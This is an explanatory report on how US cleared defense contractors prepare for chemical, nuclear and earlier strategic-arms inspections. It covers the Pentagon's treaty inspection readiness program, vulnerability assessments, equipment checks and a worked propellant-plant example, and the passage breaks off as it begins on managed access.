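# Preparing Cleared Defense Contractor Facilities to Host Arms Control Inspectors

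## Classified work in private plants and the inspections that can reach it

An arms control inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials who check whether a country is keeping a treaty. Many of the places they need to see are military bases or government laboratories, but some are private factories. American companies build missiles, handle treaty-restricted chemicals and process nuclear fuel, and some also do classified military work on the same premises. If inspectors visit one of these sites, their hosts have to show them enough to judge compliance with the treaty and keep them away from everything else. Some inspections come with only a few hours' notice, so most of the preparation has to happen before an inspection is announced.

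The government uses the term "cleared defense contractor" for a security-cleared firm that has classified contracts with the Department of Defense. This definition appears in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the current online text of the federal rule on classified information held by private companies.

In September 2025 President Trump signed an order restoring "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). The House voted in July 2026 to write the change into law, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In late October the new name still rested on the order alone, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*. The regulations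 and treaty instructions that matter to contractors still use the older name.

### How a company gets cleared

A company cannot apply for a clearance on its own. It needs a sponsor, which can be a government office with classified work to assign or a cleared contractor that wants to subcontract part of a job. The sponsor explains to the government's security authority why the work requires classified information. For defense work, that authority is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. In 2020 DCSA oversaw about 12,500 cleared companies, divisions and branch offices, according to the preamble to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

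If the firm passes, it gets a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that its site is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. Officials classify information as Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. To keep classified documents or parts in the building, the firm needs a separate approval of its arrangements for guarding them.

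Much of the vetting concerns foreign influence. The firm must be organized under American law and located on American territory. If a foreign owner or investor could influence its decisions in a way that puts classified information at risk, the firm remains ineligible until it takes measures to block or limit that influence.

The facility security officer, an employee and US citizen cleared to the same level as the site, runs security day to day. A more senior manager remains accountable for the whole security program and cannot delegate that accountability. The company inspects itself at least once a year. DCSA also conducts reviews, sometimes unannounced, in which its staff may examine any area under the company's control.

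So contractors are used to inspectors, but DCSA's reviewers work for the contractor's own government and come to make sure that outsiders can't get at classified information. If a firm does badly, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, and the firm cannot bid for new classified contracts while the clearance is invalid. If DCSA revokes the clearance, the firm has to return or dispose of all the classified material it has.

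The secrets belong to the government customers, the military or other government offices that award the contracts. With each classified contract, the customer specifies what is classified and how the firm must protect it, so a plant with six customers may be working under six sets of instructions. The firm has no authority to relax any of them. If a contract contains no instructions about foreigners, the firm must by default withhold from them any government information that isn't already public.

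Some classified work belongs to special access programs, which restrict access more tightly than their classification level alone would. Only a senior official with specific authority can create such a program. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can also "carve out" a special access program, which means that DCSA, the agency that normally reviews the plant, does not oversee that part of it.

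The people who would normally plan for an inspection team's visit may not know what is in a particular room. To address this, the Department of the Air Force's standing instruction, *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Treaties and Agreements* (2026), directs units to refer any arms control question that involves a special access program to designated security offices.

### Why a treaty inspection is awkward for these firms

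When the United States joins a treaty with inspections, it promises other countries that their inspectors, or those of an international body, can see certain sites. This binds the state, but the company that owns a site has made no such promise, and its existing obligations mostly require it to keep outsiders away from classified work.

The most serious of these concern classified information. Under the industrial security rule, "access" means the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information. An inspector who walks past an uncovered component and could learn something classified from its shape therefore has access, even if nobody hands over a document. The rule also covers contracts whose workers do not need classified information, if the firm cannot reasonably prevent them from seeing or overhearing it.

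Export law also covers some unclassified material. The eCFR text treats a transfer of controlled articles or data to a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. "Technical data" includes drawings, plans and photographs of defense articles. A foreign inspector who photographs an unclassified machine tool could therefore raise an export question.

The company also has its own proprietary information, such as a production recipe or the name of a supplier. A leak could help a competitor even if it would not help a foreign army. The industrial security rule is meant to protect the government's secrets, so the company has to work out for itself which of its trade secrets a visitor might learn.

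Cleared firms receive foreign visitors under an established procedure. A foreigner who wants to discuss classified work normally applies through an embassy. The US government then decides what the company may disclose, and the company can still decline the visit. The company is forbidden to tell the visitor how much access the government has authorized.

Very little of this applies to a treaty inspection. The inspectors may arrive within a day or so, the state remains bound by its promise even if the firm is reluctant, and officials have to discuss any limits on what inspectors may see with the inspectors.

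Suppose one building at a plant handles a chemical restricted by treaty, and the building next door houses a special access program on aircraft coatings. The inspectors are interested in the first building, but on the way there they may see what is being unloaded at the second or ask why it has its own ventilation. The security officer may know the answer but cannot give it. The officials from Washington who manage the inspection may not have access to the program, and the military office that owns it may be a thousand miles away and unaware that inspectors are on site.

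The industrial security rule leaves agencies free to give access to anyone they designate, so a contractor's government customer could legally let an inspector see a given item. The customer may well be unwilling, and someone has to ask it in time.

Under managed access, inspectors check compliance within agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. In nuclear inspections, the United States can go further by using the national security exclusion, its right to keep activities of direct national security significance outside the inspections entirely. The Pentagon also advises sites in advance through its Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program.

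### The inspections that have reached contractors, or could

Five kinds of inspection matter for private plants, and they differ a lot in how much warning the plant gets.

Portal monitoring, the most persistent kind of inspection, stationed inspectors permanently at a plant's exits to check what left. Routine inspections cover sites that a country has declared under a treaty. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requests against another. Complementary access is the nuclear counterpart in some respects. It is a short-notice visit by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that supplements the agency's ordinary safeguards inspections. In an observation overflight, foreign officials photograph the plant from an aircraft without entering it.

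| Inspection | Treaty | Who inspects | Notice | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal monitoring | INF Treaty (1987) and START (1991) | Soviet, later Russian, officials | None needed: inspectors were stationed at the plant | Over. START expired in December 2009, and the US left the INF Treaty in August 2019 |
| Routine, strategic arms | New START (2010) | Russian officials | 32 hours | Expired on 4 February 2026 |
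| Routine, chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 24 to 120 hours, depending on the chemicals | In force |
| Routine, nuclear | US–IAEA safeguards agreement | IAEA | Usually a day to a week | In force since 1980 |
| Challenge | Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW, possibly with an observer from the requesting state | 12 hours before arrival in the country | In force |
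| Complementary access | US–IAEA Additional Protocol | IAEA | 2 to 24 hours, exceptionally less | In force since 2009 |
| Observation overflight | Open Skies Treaty | Officials of other member states | 72 hours | The US left in November 2020; other members remain |

The treaties between Washington and Moscow that gave inspectors access to American missile plants all ended well before New START expired. According to the Department of the Air Force, New START required each side to declare its production facilities but did not open them to inspection. Inspectors went to sites where missiles and bombers were based, stored, maintained, converted or tested. A contractor that made rocket motors therefore had much less to prepare for under New START than it would have had in the era of portal monitoring.

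The Air Force's March 2026 instruction includes neither the INF Treaty nor Open Skies in its list of agreements that apply to the service. The list is not meant to be complete, but the omissions are consistent with the American withdrawals from both treaties. The instruction still requires orders sending aircraft through Europe to mention Open Skies, presumably because other countries continue to fly there under the treaty.

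In late 2026, the arms control inspections a contractor could face are chemical and nuclear. Chemical challenge inspections have the wider reach because they can go to any location under a member state's jurisdiction. The Air Force prepares for them by holding one challenge inspection exercise every three years at a government-owned, contractor-operated site.

Nuclear inspections are narrower. The United States, a recognized nuclear weapon state, accepted IAEA safeguards voluntarily. The safeguards exclude military sites, and the agency's inspectors regularly visit only four American facilities. Defense contractors near a declared site could still be affected. Complementary access lets inspectors follow up on doubts about nuclear material by asking to see undeclared places at or near a declared site, and those places might contain a contractor's unrelated work.

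The agreements do not define "near". For planning, the Air Force counts as near any of its activities that are within ten miles of a declared location or that have a business relationship with it at any distance. It also counts work it has contracted out as one of its equities, the treaty-planning term for a program, activity or piece of information at a site that its owner wants kept from inspectors. A supplier several states away can therefore fall within the Air Force's review. This definition is deliberately cautious and doesn't give the IAEA any right to visit the supplier.

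### Who deals with the inspectors

As the inspected state, the United States owes the other side access and has to answer for any refusal. A host team of officials represents it and negotiates with the inspectors. Several departments may have a stake in a single visit. For nuclear inspections, the Department of the Air Force says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Department of Commerce, Defense, Energy or State can take the lead, depending on whose activity or site is involved.

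Escorts accompany the inspectors and serve as their point of contact. Under New START, inspectors already in the country gave certain formal notifications directly to the American escorts. Escorts also watched for intelligence gathering. If a Russian inspector's questions or movements seemed suspicious, the base's own escort reported them to the local treaty compliance officer, who told the chief of the national escort team.

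That national team came from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that carries out American arms control inspections abroad and escorts foreign inspectors at home. DTRA's *On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate*, an undated web page from the New START years, lists escort duty for Russian teams at strategic sites and for OPCW inspectors at declared Defense Department sites. Another undated DTRA page, *On-Site Inspection & Building Capacity Directorate*, also lists monitors and escorts for Open Skies flights.

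The Department of Commerce, not DTRA, leads an inspection at a commercial chemical plant, even if the company that owns the plant also has classified defense contracts. Such a company may have to deal with Commerce about the inspection and with its military customers about what the inspectors must not see.

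## The Pentagon's treaty inspection readiness program

A contractor expecting inspectors could seek advice from the Pentagon's Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP) long before any escort team arrived. The latest full public text of the program's rules is a six-page instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009). By September 2026 the instruction was no longer on the Pentagon's public list, so it is best read as a record of how the program was meant to work from 2009 until some unknown later date.

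### What the program was for

The instruction defines the program as a "security preparedness and outreach program". It taught people about security during arms control inspections, and it advised and assisted sites that inspectors could visit or fly over. It had its own specially trained staff but was supposed to borrow experts from existing government offices where feasible, to save money and avoid duplication.

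Contractors got this help only if someone asked for it. The instruction did not give DTRA, the agency in charge, the power to inspect firms, order changes or punish firms for ignoring advice.

Treaty compliance review is one of several other Pentagon activities that sound similar to the readiness program. It is done by Defense Department bodies that the Department of the Air Force calls Compliance Review Groups. Each group monitors whether the Defense Department's own activities break a particular treaty, and the official who manages that treaty chairs the group. A review group might ask whether a new missile exceeds an agreed limit, while the readiness program's advisers worried about what an inspector could learn on the way to see the missile. The advisers relied on the under secretary for acquisition for guidance on compliance and didn't interpret the treaty themselves.

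DTRA's readiness advisers worked with a site's own staff before a visit, and the inspectors might never know the advisers had been there. DTRA also supplied the escorts who dealt with foreign inspectors during the visit, so the program is easily confused with escort duty.

DCSA's security reviews differ from the readiness program's assistance because a cleared firm must accept them and can lose its clearance over the results. But the Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, could lend staff to the program's assistance teams, so a firm that asked for advice might have received it from an employee of the agency that oversaw its clearance. The instruction contains no promise that the employee would keep quiet about any lapse they noticed. This may have made some firms slower to ask for help, though that is a guess.

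### From 1990 to the 2009 instruction

The Defense Department started the readiness program in 1990 in response to a rush of new treaties at the end of the Cold War. It had created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty (Willford, 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*). In May 1990, President George H. W. Bush told the agency to prepare for several more agreements, including START and a ban on chemical weapons.

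The worry was about private defense firms, which START, Open Skies and the chemical agreements would expose to monitors at the gate, aircraft overhead and inspectors inside the plant. According to Willford, the program was meant to let the United States keep its treaty promises while firms protected classified or proprietary information unrelated to the treaties.

The preparation began well before the inspections. In 1990, none of those three treaties had been signed. START took effect in December 1994, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The INF Treaty was the exception, because Soviet monitors had been at a rocket motor plant in Utah since July 1988.

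The On-Site Inspection Agency took over the program on June 25, 1992, the date of a Pentagon memorandum that set out the program's policy. A department-wide directive replaced the memorandum in July 1996. The directive, published as Baybutt's *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1996), made the agency the program's "executive agent" and created a coordination group to bring in other parts of the Pentagon. It also contained the rule on consulting a plant's military customers, which later versions kept almost unchanged.

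The Pentagon opened the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) in October 1998. Harahan and Bennett describe its beginnings in *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency*. Because DTRA absorbed the On-Site Inspection Agency, the readiness program needed a new directive. The Department of Defense (2000) issued it in December 2000 and put DTRA in charge of the program.

That directive made two changes that mattered to companies. Under the 1996 text, the On-Site Inspection Agency was to advise and support defense plants that were vulnerable during arms control activities, whether or not they asked. Under the 2000 text, DTRA would do this "on an as requested basis". The 2000 text also allowed the government to charge non-defense agencies and plants for help, which the 1996 text had not mentioned.

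People outside the Defense Department, including foreign nationals, could ask the program for advice on arms control security. Starting in 2000, DTRA also had to coordinate with a Pentagon security policy office to make sure these contacts did not undercut U.S. negotiating positions.

The 2009 version mostly reorganized the program. The Pentagon reissued the directive as an instruction, changed DTRA's title from executive agent to "lead agent", and gave security oversight to the under secretary for intelligence. It also limited the coordination group to federal officers and employees, so contractors could receive the program's advice but not serve on the group that planned it.

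### Who did what

DTRA recruited, trained and equipped the assistance teams. It also studied what arms control inspections could reveal about American interests, supplied counterintelligence support and produced educational material. For this work, it reported to the under secretary for acquisition. The under secretary for intelligence set security policy and received updates at least quarterly through the director of security.

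DTRA chaired the coordination group, which discussed requirements, security risks, training and software. It invited the military services and other Defense Department organizations, and could invite other government agencies after consulting the under secretary for acquisition. In the 1990s the program's members already included the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce, the CIA and the FBI. Commerce had reason to take part because it leads chemical inspections at commercial plants.

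Most of the specialist knowledge came from other agencies, which contributed when DTRA asked:

| Organization | Contribution under the 2009 instruction |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Advice on securing information systems and on operations security (stopping unclassified clues from adding up to a secret), plus research and staff for the teams |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Intelligence from all sources, analysis of technology transfer, published literature and overhead images, and staff |
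| Defense Information Systems Agency | Research on communications, and staff for assessments |
| Defense Security Service (now DCSA) | Help for contractor plants, information on countermeasures, training through its academy, and staff |
| Military services and other Defense Department components | Security guidance for their own commands, approval of requests for help, and staff |

A plant's security officer knows what the plant makes and which documents are classified, but may not know what a foreign government has already worked out from journal articles and satellite images. Without that knowledge, the officer can't easily tell which further details would be damaging. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst can help with that part of the security vulnerability assessment, the review that rates how an inspection could expose each equity.

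Special access programs needed separate handling. The under secretary for policy gave guidance to the offices that run them so that the readiness program's help would be adequate for their work too. The public text doesn't cover how an assistance team dealt with a room that most of its members weren't authorized to know about.

### One plant, three customers

Under the Department of Defense's 2009 instruction, the component that administered or funded a contract at an industrial plant was responsible for any action affecting that plant. (Components are the military services, the defense agencies and the department's other main organizations.) If several components administered or funded contracts there, any contact with the plant about the readiness program had to be coordinated with all of them.

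Suppose a plant tests gas mask filters for the Army, using a chemical restricted by the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also machines sonar housings for the Navy in the same building and builds a sensor upstairs under an Air Force special access program. The security officer thinks a chemical inspection is likely and wants an assistance team to visit.

The Army, Navy and Air Force all fund contracts at the plant, so they fit the rule's wording equally well. The Army's work is what would attract the inspectors, but the rule doesn't refer to the reason for the inspection. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers contracts for the services, would be a fourth candidate if it handles one of these contracts. The instruction provides no way to choose among them, so the components would have had to agree among themselves.

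The Army, the Navy and the Air Force's program office all have to join the discussion before the team visits. The Army wants inspectors to see the filter laboratory well enough to leave satisfied. The Navy wants the sonar housings out of sight, but the only route to the laboratory runs past them. The Air Force's program office may not want the team to know that the upstairs room is special. It might insist on advisers with the right access, or prefer to make its own arrangements for that floor.

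These wishes can conflict. If the Navy blocks the corridor, the laboratory becomes harder to reach and may look deliberately hidden. The instruction required coordination but did not define it, and it gave no component an explicit veto over another's actions. Each component approved requests for the program's help, but the instruction did not specify whether a company that wrote directly to DTRA needed a customer's approval first.

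The rule also applied only within the Defense Department. It did not require DTRA to consult NASA, even if the plant had a NASA contract as well.

Still, it's hard to see a much simpler rule working. Without the existing rule, an adviser called in by the Army could have recommended an inspection route that exposed the Navy's housings, with nobody from the Navy present. But the rule made planning slower, and the short notice of a chemical challenge inspection leaves little chance of getting three services to agree on a corridor. A plant that wanted to benefit from the program therefore had to start before any inspection was expected.

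### What contractors received, and who paid

The most direct service to a company was a visit from an assistance team. DTRA provided the team's trained core, and the other agencies added specialists. Willford describes how the On-Site Inspection Agency used vulnerability assessments and technical advice from many parts of the government to help private businesses plan for intrusive inspections.

The program also ran workshops and specialized courses. The 1996 directive had the On-Site Inspection Agency work with the Department of Defense Security Institute to develop training for industrial and government security staff. Later versions of the directive gave that role to the Defense Security Service's academy. The Department of Energy, which has many sensitive sites, helped with everything from assessing facilities to developing courses.

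The program also produced many outreach publications, including DTRA's fact sheet *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program* (2002). Most companies probably encountered the program through these publications, since a brochure can reach thousands of plants while a team can visit only one at a time. DTRA's website still linked to the program in February 2013.

The number of plants the teams visited is unclear. Neither the two directives nor the 2009 instruction includes a count of visits or a budget. The program's parent, the On-Site Inspection Agency, grew from 241 people at the end of 1990 to more than 840 by the end of 1996. But Willford attributes much of the early growth to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which required a great many inspections abroad, so the readiness program's share of the staff could have been quite small.

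DTRA drew up the program's budget and spent it. The 2009 instruction does not provide for charging defense contractors for help protecting the Defense Department's equities, so that help was presumably free.

Companies with no defense work, such as some chemical manufacturers, faced more hurdles. They could ask for advice, but DTRA needed the under secretary for acquisition's approval to give it and had to coordinate with a Pentagon policy office. The help was "subject to reimbursement, as appropriate", so officials could charge for it or waive the charge. The same provision covered the Department of Energy and other agencies outside the Pentagon.

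Two plants expecting the same kind of chemical inspection could get quite different terms if one had a defense program to protect and the other had only its own trade secrets. That makes sense for a program the Pentagon paid for, but it gave the least generous terms to firms with no defense customer.

Even if the program's advice is free, following it can cost a company money, since covering equipment, moving documents, training escorts and stopping a production line all can. Commands and other components involved in arms control had to have "cost-effective" security plans, but the instruction doesn't deal with the company's own costs or specify whether a private plant could recover them.

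### Whether it still exists

The best evidence on the status of the readiness program's instruction, 5205.10, is the Department of War's list of current Pentagon instructions, *DoW Instructions*. In early September 2026 the list did not include 5205.10, going straight from 5205.08 to 5205.11.

The Pentagon probably canceled the instruction or merged it into something else. If it had only become restricted, it should still have appeared on the list, which includes the titles of classified instructions and of others that readers can open only with a department certificate.

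A commercial catalog of standards, however, lists a version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2018), dated August 31, 2018, as active. The entry shows that the instruction survived until at least 2018. Its statement of purpose matches the 2009 one, which suggests that the 2018 change did not alter the program's aims. But a reseller can easily miss a cancellation, so the Pentagon's list deserves more trust on what is in force.

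DTRA could continue advising sites under its general duties or a different title even though the instruction has ended. Demand must have fallen after the missile treaties and U.S. membership in Open Skies ended, but chemical and nuclear inspections continue and still require preparation.

The Department of the Air Force now appears to do much of that preparation itself. Its March 2026 instruction does not include the readiness program in its list of abbreviations. An Air Force policy office reviews security vulnerability assessments and managed access procedures on request, the service's investigators provide counterintelligence support, and its arms control center trains staff. If an Air Force site faces a chemical challenge inspection, a base assistance team must deploy within 12 hours of formal notification. The team includes DTRA liaison officers, so the agency still helps prepare the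 site.

These arrangements are designed for the Air Force's own bases and programs. A private plant might benefit through an Air Force contract, but the instruction doesn't establish a general advice service for outside companies like the one DTRA ran. A contractor looking for help in late 2026 would probably have to start by asking its military customers or DCSA whether DTRA still sends anyone.

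## Working out what an inspector could learn

Whether or not a site gets outside help, its preparation starts with a security vulnerability assessment. The assessors list the site's equities, work out how an inspection could expose each one and rate the danger. In the Department of the Air Force, the unit that owns an equity can do the assessment with its own security staff. Headquarters then stores the results in a database, along with each program's location and a contact. If IAEA inspectors ask to see a place with two hours' notice, the Air Force can use the database to tell the host team which programs are nearby.

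When a contractor has to report an activity under the Additional Protocol, it notifies its program manager, the government official who runs the military program it works on. Under the Pentagon's contracting rules, the manager must then either assess whether and how inspectors could have access, or justify in writing keeping them out.

The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2008) directed the military services and defense agencies to request assessments from the readiness program when they needed them. The 2019 version that replaced it omits this instruction, so the Pentagon may have been relying less on the program by then.

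### Why an ordinary security review isn't enough

The Defense Security Service (DSS) also used the name "vulnerability assessment" for its routine reviews of cleared contractors, which causes some confusion. According to DSS (2016), its teams checked whether a firm was following the rules by comparing the firm's security program with each chapter of the industrial security manual and interviewing staff. The Department of Defense (2004) checklist for special access programs is similar. One of its questions is whether staff copy Top Secret material only with specific approval.

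These reviews largely assume that uncleared people stay outside, or come in by arrangement after staff have put sensitive items out of sight. A plant could pass with a classified part in plain view in a workshop, as long as everyone who works there is cleared to see it. A treaty assessment assumes that a foreign official will walk through the workshop.

Some of the Americans accompanying that official may also pose a security risk. In 2004 guidance, the Department of Defense warned sites to protect their secrets from uncleared US government personnel as well as from foreign inspectors.

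### From a list of equities to a site plan

The 2004 guidance contains a short public account of how to prepare, based on the methods of operations security.

The assessors begin by listing what they need to protect. The Department of Defense included anything that could harm national security, transfer technology or reveal proprietary information if an inspector learned it. The entries have to be precise. "The shape of the cavity inside the propellant is classified" is more useful to a planner than "Building 4 is sensitive" because it identifies what must stay out of sight. The list also has to include work unrelated to the treaty. In 2018 the U.S. Air Force told its commands to assess their programs for nuclear inspections even if the programs were not nuclear and were nowhere near a declared site.

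Next, the assessors look at what the treaty allows inspectors to do, which could include entering buildings, reading records, interviewing staff, taking measurements and samples, and photographing things. Each of these can expose different equities:

| What inspectors do | What they could learn by accident |
|---|---|
| Walk to the place they came to see | The size and shape of anything visible from the route |
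| Take photographs | Details in the background, which an analyst can enlarge later |
| Use measuring instruments | The weight, dimensions or composition of a part |
| Take samples | Traces of an ingredient that another building uses |
| Read records | Suppliers, quantities and delivery dates |
| Interview staff | Why the plant does something in an unusual way |
| Watch traffic | Which buildings work at night, and when shipments leave |

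The assessors then rate the danger to each equity. The Air Force's instruction requires a rating but includes no scale, so two assessors could rate the same room differently. Any sensible scale would have to combine the chance that an inspector notices something with the damage if they do. A moderately important part beside the main road and a vital one behind two locked doors might get the same rating for different reasons.

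For each serious exposure, the assessors choose a countermeasure. The Department of Defense advised weighing feasibility, ease of use, effectiveness and overall cost. Shrouding and other limits on access are common choices, but sometimes taking the inspectors down a different corridor is enough.

The last step is to write the choices into a site protection plan, which the 2004 guidance calls an inspection readiness plan. A usable plan has to name the person responsible for each task and state how long it takes.

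In nuclear inspections, the assessment results also help officials decide whether to exclude the IAEA from a site. If officials lack essential information about a facility, the Department of Defense requires them to exclude the IAEA until they receive it. A late or careless assessment can therefore keep inspectors out of a site they could safely have visited.

### How harmless details add up

A weakness of going through equities one at a time is that an inspector can combine several observations that are harmless separately. The Department of Defense uses the term "program sensitive information" for unclassified details of this kind, which don't describe a special access program directly but could reveal its nature to someone without access to it.

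Suppose a foreign analyst can think of 60 projects that a windowless building might house. An inspector notices drums of an unusual ingredient outside, and only one in four of the projects would use it, so 15 remain. The building's staff test their product only at night. If that fits one in four of the remaining projects, about four are left. The inspector then sees an infrared camera pointed at the place where a rocket's exhaust would be. If only a quarter of the remaining projects would need one, the analyst is left with one likely project.

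The numbers are invented. Real clues often overlap, so the list would usually shrink more slowly. Still, nobody had to see a classified document or enter the building to shorten the list. The analyst can also use satellite photographs, job advertisements and whatever inspectors noticed at other plants.

This makes it hard to assess a site by asking each department for its secrets. The purchasing office knows about the drums, the test crew knows about the schedule, and both may reasonably think they have nothing to hide. Someone has to look at all the clues together and decide which one to remove. Removing the camera might be enough, and would be much cheaper than hiding the drums and moving the tests to daytime.

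### Programs that the security officer may not know about

The facility security officer is best placed to collect the clues but may not be cleared for every program on the site. Some special access programs are "unacknowledged", meaning that people with access may not confirm the program's existence to anyone without access. For these programs, the Department of Defense allowed cover stories with plausible but fictitious objectives. A security officer could therefore assess a room carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because the description of the room was false.

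The program's own security staff have to cover this gap. In 2004 the Department of Defense required every special access program to consider treaty inspections in its vulnerability assessments and before officials approved a new facility. A special access program that wanted help from the readiness program had to go through the Pentagon or service office that oversaw it, presumably because a direct request would have revealed that the site had something to protect. In most cases, someone who knew both the treaty and the special access rules would reach the site within 24 hours of the government's notification.

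The current rules cover inspections in much less detail. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) has two short paragraphs on arms control. They require protection against unauthorized or inadvertent disclosure during treaty verification, including overflights. They also state that the need to comply with an international organization does not by itself authorize anyone to reveal a program. The chapter on visits has headings for companies, government offices and members of Congress but none for treaty inspectors.

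The manual also requires approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense before anyone discloses a special access program to a foreign government, unless they have delegated the decision. That approval is unlikely to come in the few hours before an inspection, so program managers need to know in advance what they could show inspectors who asked about the program's building.

The Air Force deals with part of the problem by having its special program security office separately analyze the sites that other departments propose to declare to the IAEA. That office can look for conflicts that a local planner can't see. But the local planner still has to write site instructions that protect the program without describing it.

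### Checking the inspectors' equipment

An assessor can judge what a person will see from a corridor more easily than what an unfamiliar instrument will record. The United States dealt with this through its Technical Equipment Inspection program, which the On-Site Inspection Agency ran before DTRA took it over.

For chemical inspections, the work started in June 1997, when the American team went to The Hague to examine the equipment in the OPCW inspectors' warehouse, according to Rivers, Stephens and Neiderlander (1998), in *Technical Equipment Inspection (TEI) During Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Baseline*. The team looked for safety, environmental and technical security problems, and certified only some of the equipment for use at American sites.

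When inspectors later arrived in the United States, the team checked their equipment again at the point of entry to confirm that each item matched what the team had seen in The Hague and that nobody had modified it. The team also sent people to the inspected sites to help escorts and plant staff with questions about the equipment.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) was still doing these checks in 2003 for START and other agreements. In a contract notice, it sought labor to check that foreign teams' equipment and supplies were "identical" to the items on the treaty's certified list (DTRA, 2003).

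The second check guards against substitution. Someone could certify an ordinary camera and then bring one that looks the same but also records radio signals. The safety check is particularly important at a plant with explosives, where a spark from a faulty battery could kill people.

The site still has to control how inspectors use approved equipment, because a certified camera can photograph a classified part. The checks also don't limit what inspectors see and remember. They mainly help an assessor by providing a reliable list of what the instruments can do, so the site plan doesn't have to allow for every device that might exist.

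### An example: a propellant plant

A hypothetical plant with 200 employees makes solid rocket propellant. Workers pour the propellant around a metal core, let it set and pull the core out. This leaves a cavity whose shape affects how the motor burns.

The plant has sensitive work to protect in three buildings. Building 4 makes motors for a Navy missile, and the cavity's shape and one ingredient are classified. Building 9 houses an Air Force special access program on propellant with a fainter exhaust. Building 2 mixes propellant for a commercial satellite launcher, and the mixing order and temperature are trade secrets.

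The plant's planners think another country might one day request a chemical challenge inspection, claiming that Building 2 makes a banned chemical. They decide to have everything ready within 12 hours of notice. The security officer leads the work with the Navy's representative and the production manager, who looks after the trade secret. The special access program has its own security official because the security officer isn't cleared for it.

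The group walks from the gate to Building 2 and finds a rack of spare metal cores beside the road. Anyone who sees the cores can work out the shape of the cavity. Moving them indoors and using a different road is cheaper than shutting Building 4 and clearing the whole area, and work in Building 4 can then continue with the doors closed.

The waste pond is more difficult because all the buildings drain into it, so a water sample could contain traces of the classified ingredient. But the pond is one of the best places to look for a banned chemical. The planners decide to allow sampling and propose a test that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, with a plant chemist watching.

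For Building 9, the program's security official tells the planners to stop test firings and hold deliveries, without explaining why. The program uses one of the plant's three test stands. Stopping only that stand would lose 10 hours of testing, but it would also show everyone which stand mattered, so the plan is to stop all three.

These are the costs for one day of inspection:

| Equity | How inspectors could learn about it | Risk | Countermeasure | Cost |
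|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the cavity | Spare cores beside the road | High | Move the cores and use another road | 6 staff hours |
| Classified ingredient | Traces in the waste pond | Medium | Limit what the test reports | 8 staff hours |
| Special access program | Night firings and unusual deliveries | High | Stop all test stands and hold all deliveries | 4 staff hours, 30 hours of testing |
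| Commercial recipe | Screens, gauges and batch records in Building 2 | High | Finish the current batch, start no more, clear the screens and lock up the records | 5 staff hours, 16 hours of mixing |
| All three | Conversations with staff | Medium | Brief 12 people for half an hour | 6 staff hours |

The total is 29 staff hours, 30 hours of lost testing and 16 hours of lost mixing. Sending all 200 employees home for an eight-hour shift would lose 1,600 staff hours and leave nobody at the plant to answer the inspectors' questions. The slowest task, finishing the batch in Building 2, takes nine hours, so it fits within the notice period.

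The plan also has to cover requests to enter the other buildings. In Building 4, workers would cover the cores in use and pause production, adding 4 staff hours and 12 hours of lost casting. For Building 9, the program's security official keeps a separate annex to the plan that the facility security officer can't read. It allows for 20 staff hours to clear one room and 24 hours of lost work.

Before signing the plan, the security officer walks the new road with an accountant who has never been to that part of the plant. The accountant looks through an office window and notices a whiteboard listing next month's test dates. Turning the whiteboard around is easy, but none of the planners had thought to do it because they saw the board every day.

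### Where the method can fail

An assessment protects a site only against the exposures its assessors thought of. A specialist inspector may recognize something that nobody at the plant considers interesting, and a new instrument may get more information from a sample than the assessors expected.

Plans also go out of date. If the plant wins a contract in March, staff following a plan from January may lead inspectors past the new work. The Department of Defense requires special access facilities to review their operations security plans at least once a year, but that could still leave the new work unprotected for months.

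A plan can also conceal too much. The 2004 guidance included "deception" and "perception management" among the possible countermeasures, but it also required special access programs to be ready to demonstrate compliance with treaties, and it referred to giving inspectors other means of checking when a site turns down a request. Read together, these passages leave room for disguising something unrelated to the treaty, but not for misleading inspectors about what they came to check. Even a harmless disguise is risky, because inspectors who see through it have good reason to doubt everything else they hear.

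If assessors find an activity that the treaty may forbid, they need to report it to the officials who review treaty compliance and leave it out of the protection plan. Hiding it would make the site's security staff participants in any violation.

An honest plant can write a plan that would also hide a violation. If the propellant plant refused all sampling from the pond, it would completely protect the Navy's ingredient, but it would also stop inspectors from finding a banned chemical, and they could not tell which of the two the plant was hiding. The limited test takes eight staff hours and carries a small risk to the ingredient, but it lets inspectors check the accusation.

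## Managed access: admitting inspectors without showing them everything

The propellant plant's plan relies on managed access. It works only if the inspectors accept limits, such as arriving by a different road and using a water test that reports only a short list of chemicals. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contains the rules for chemical challenge inspections.

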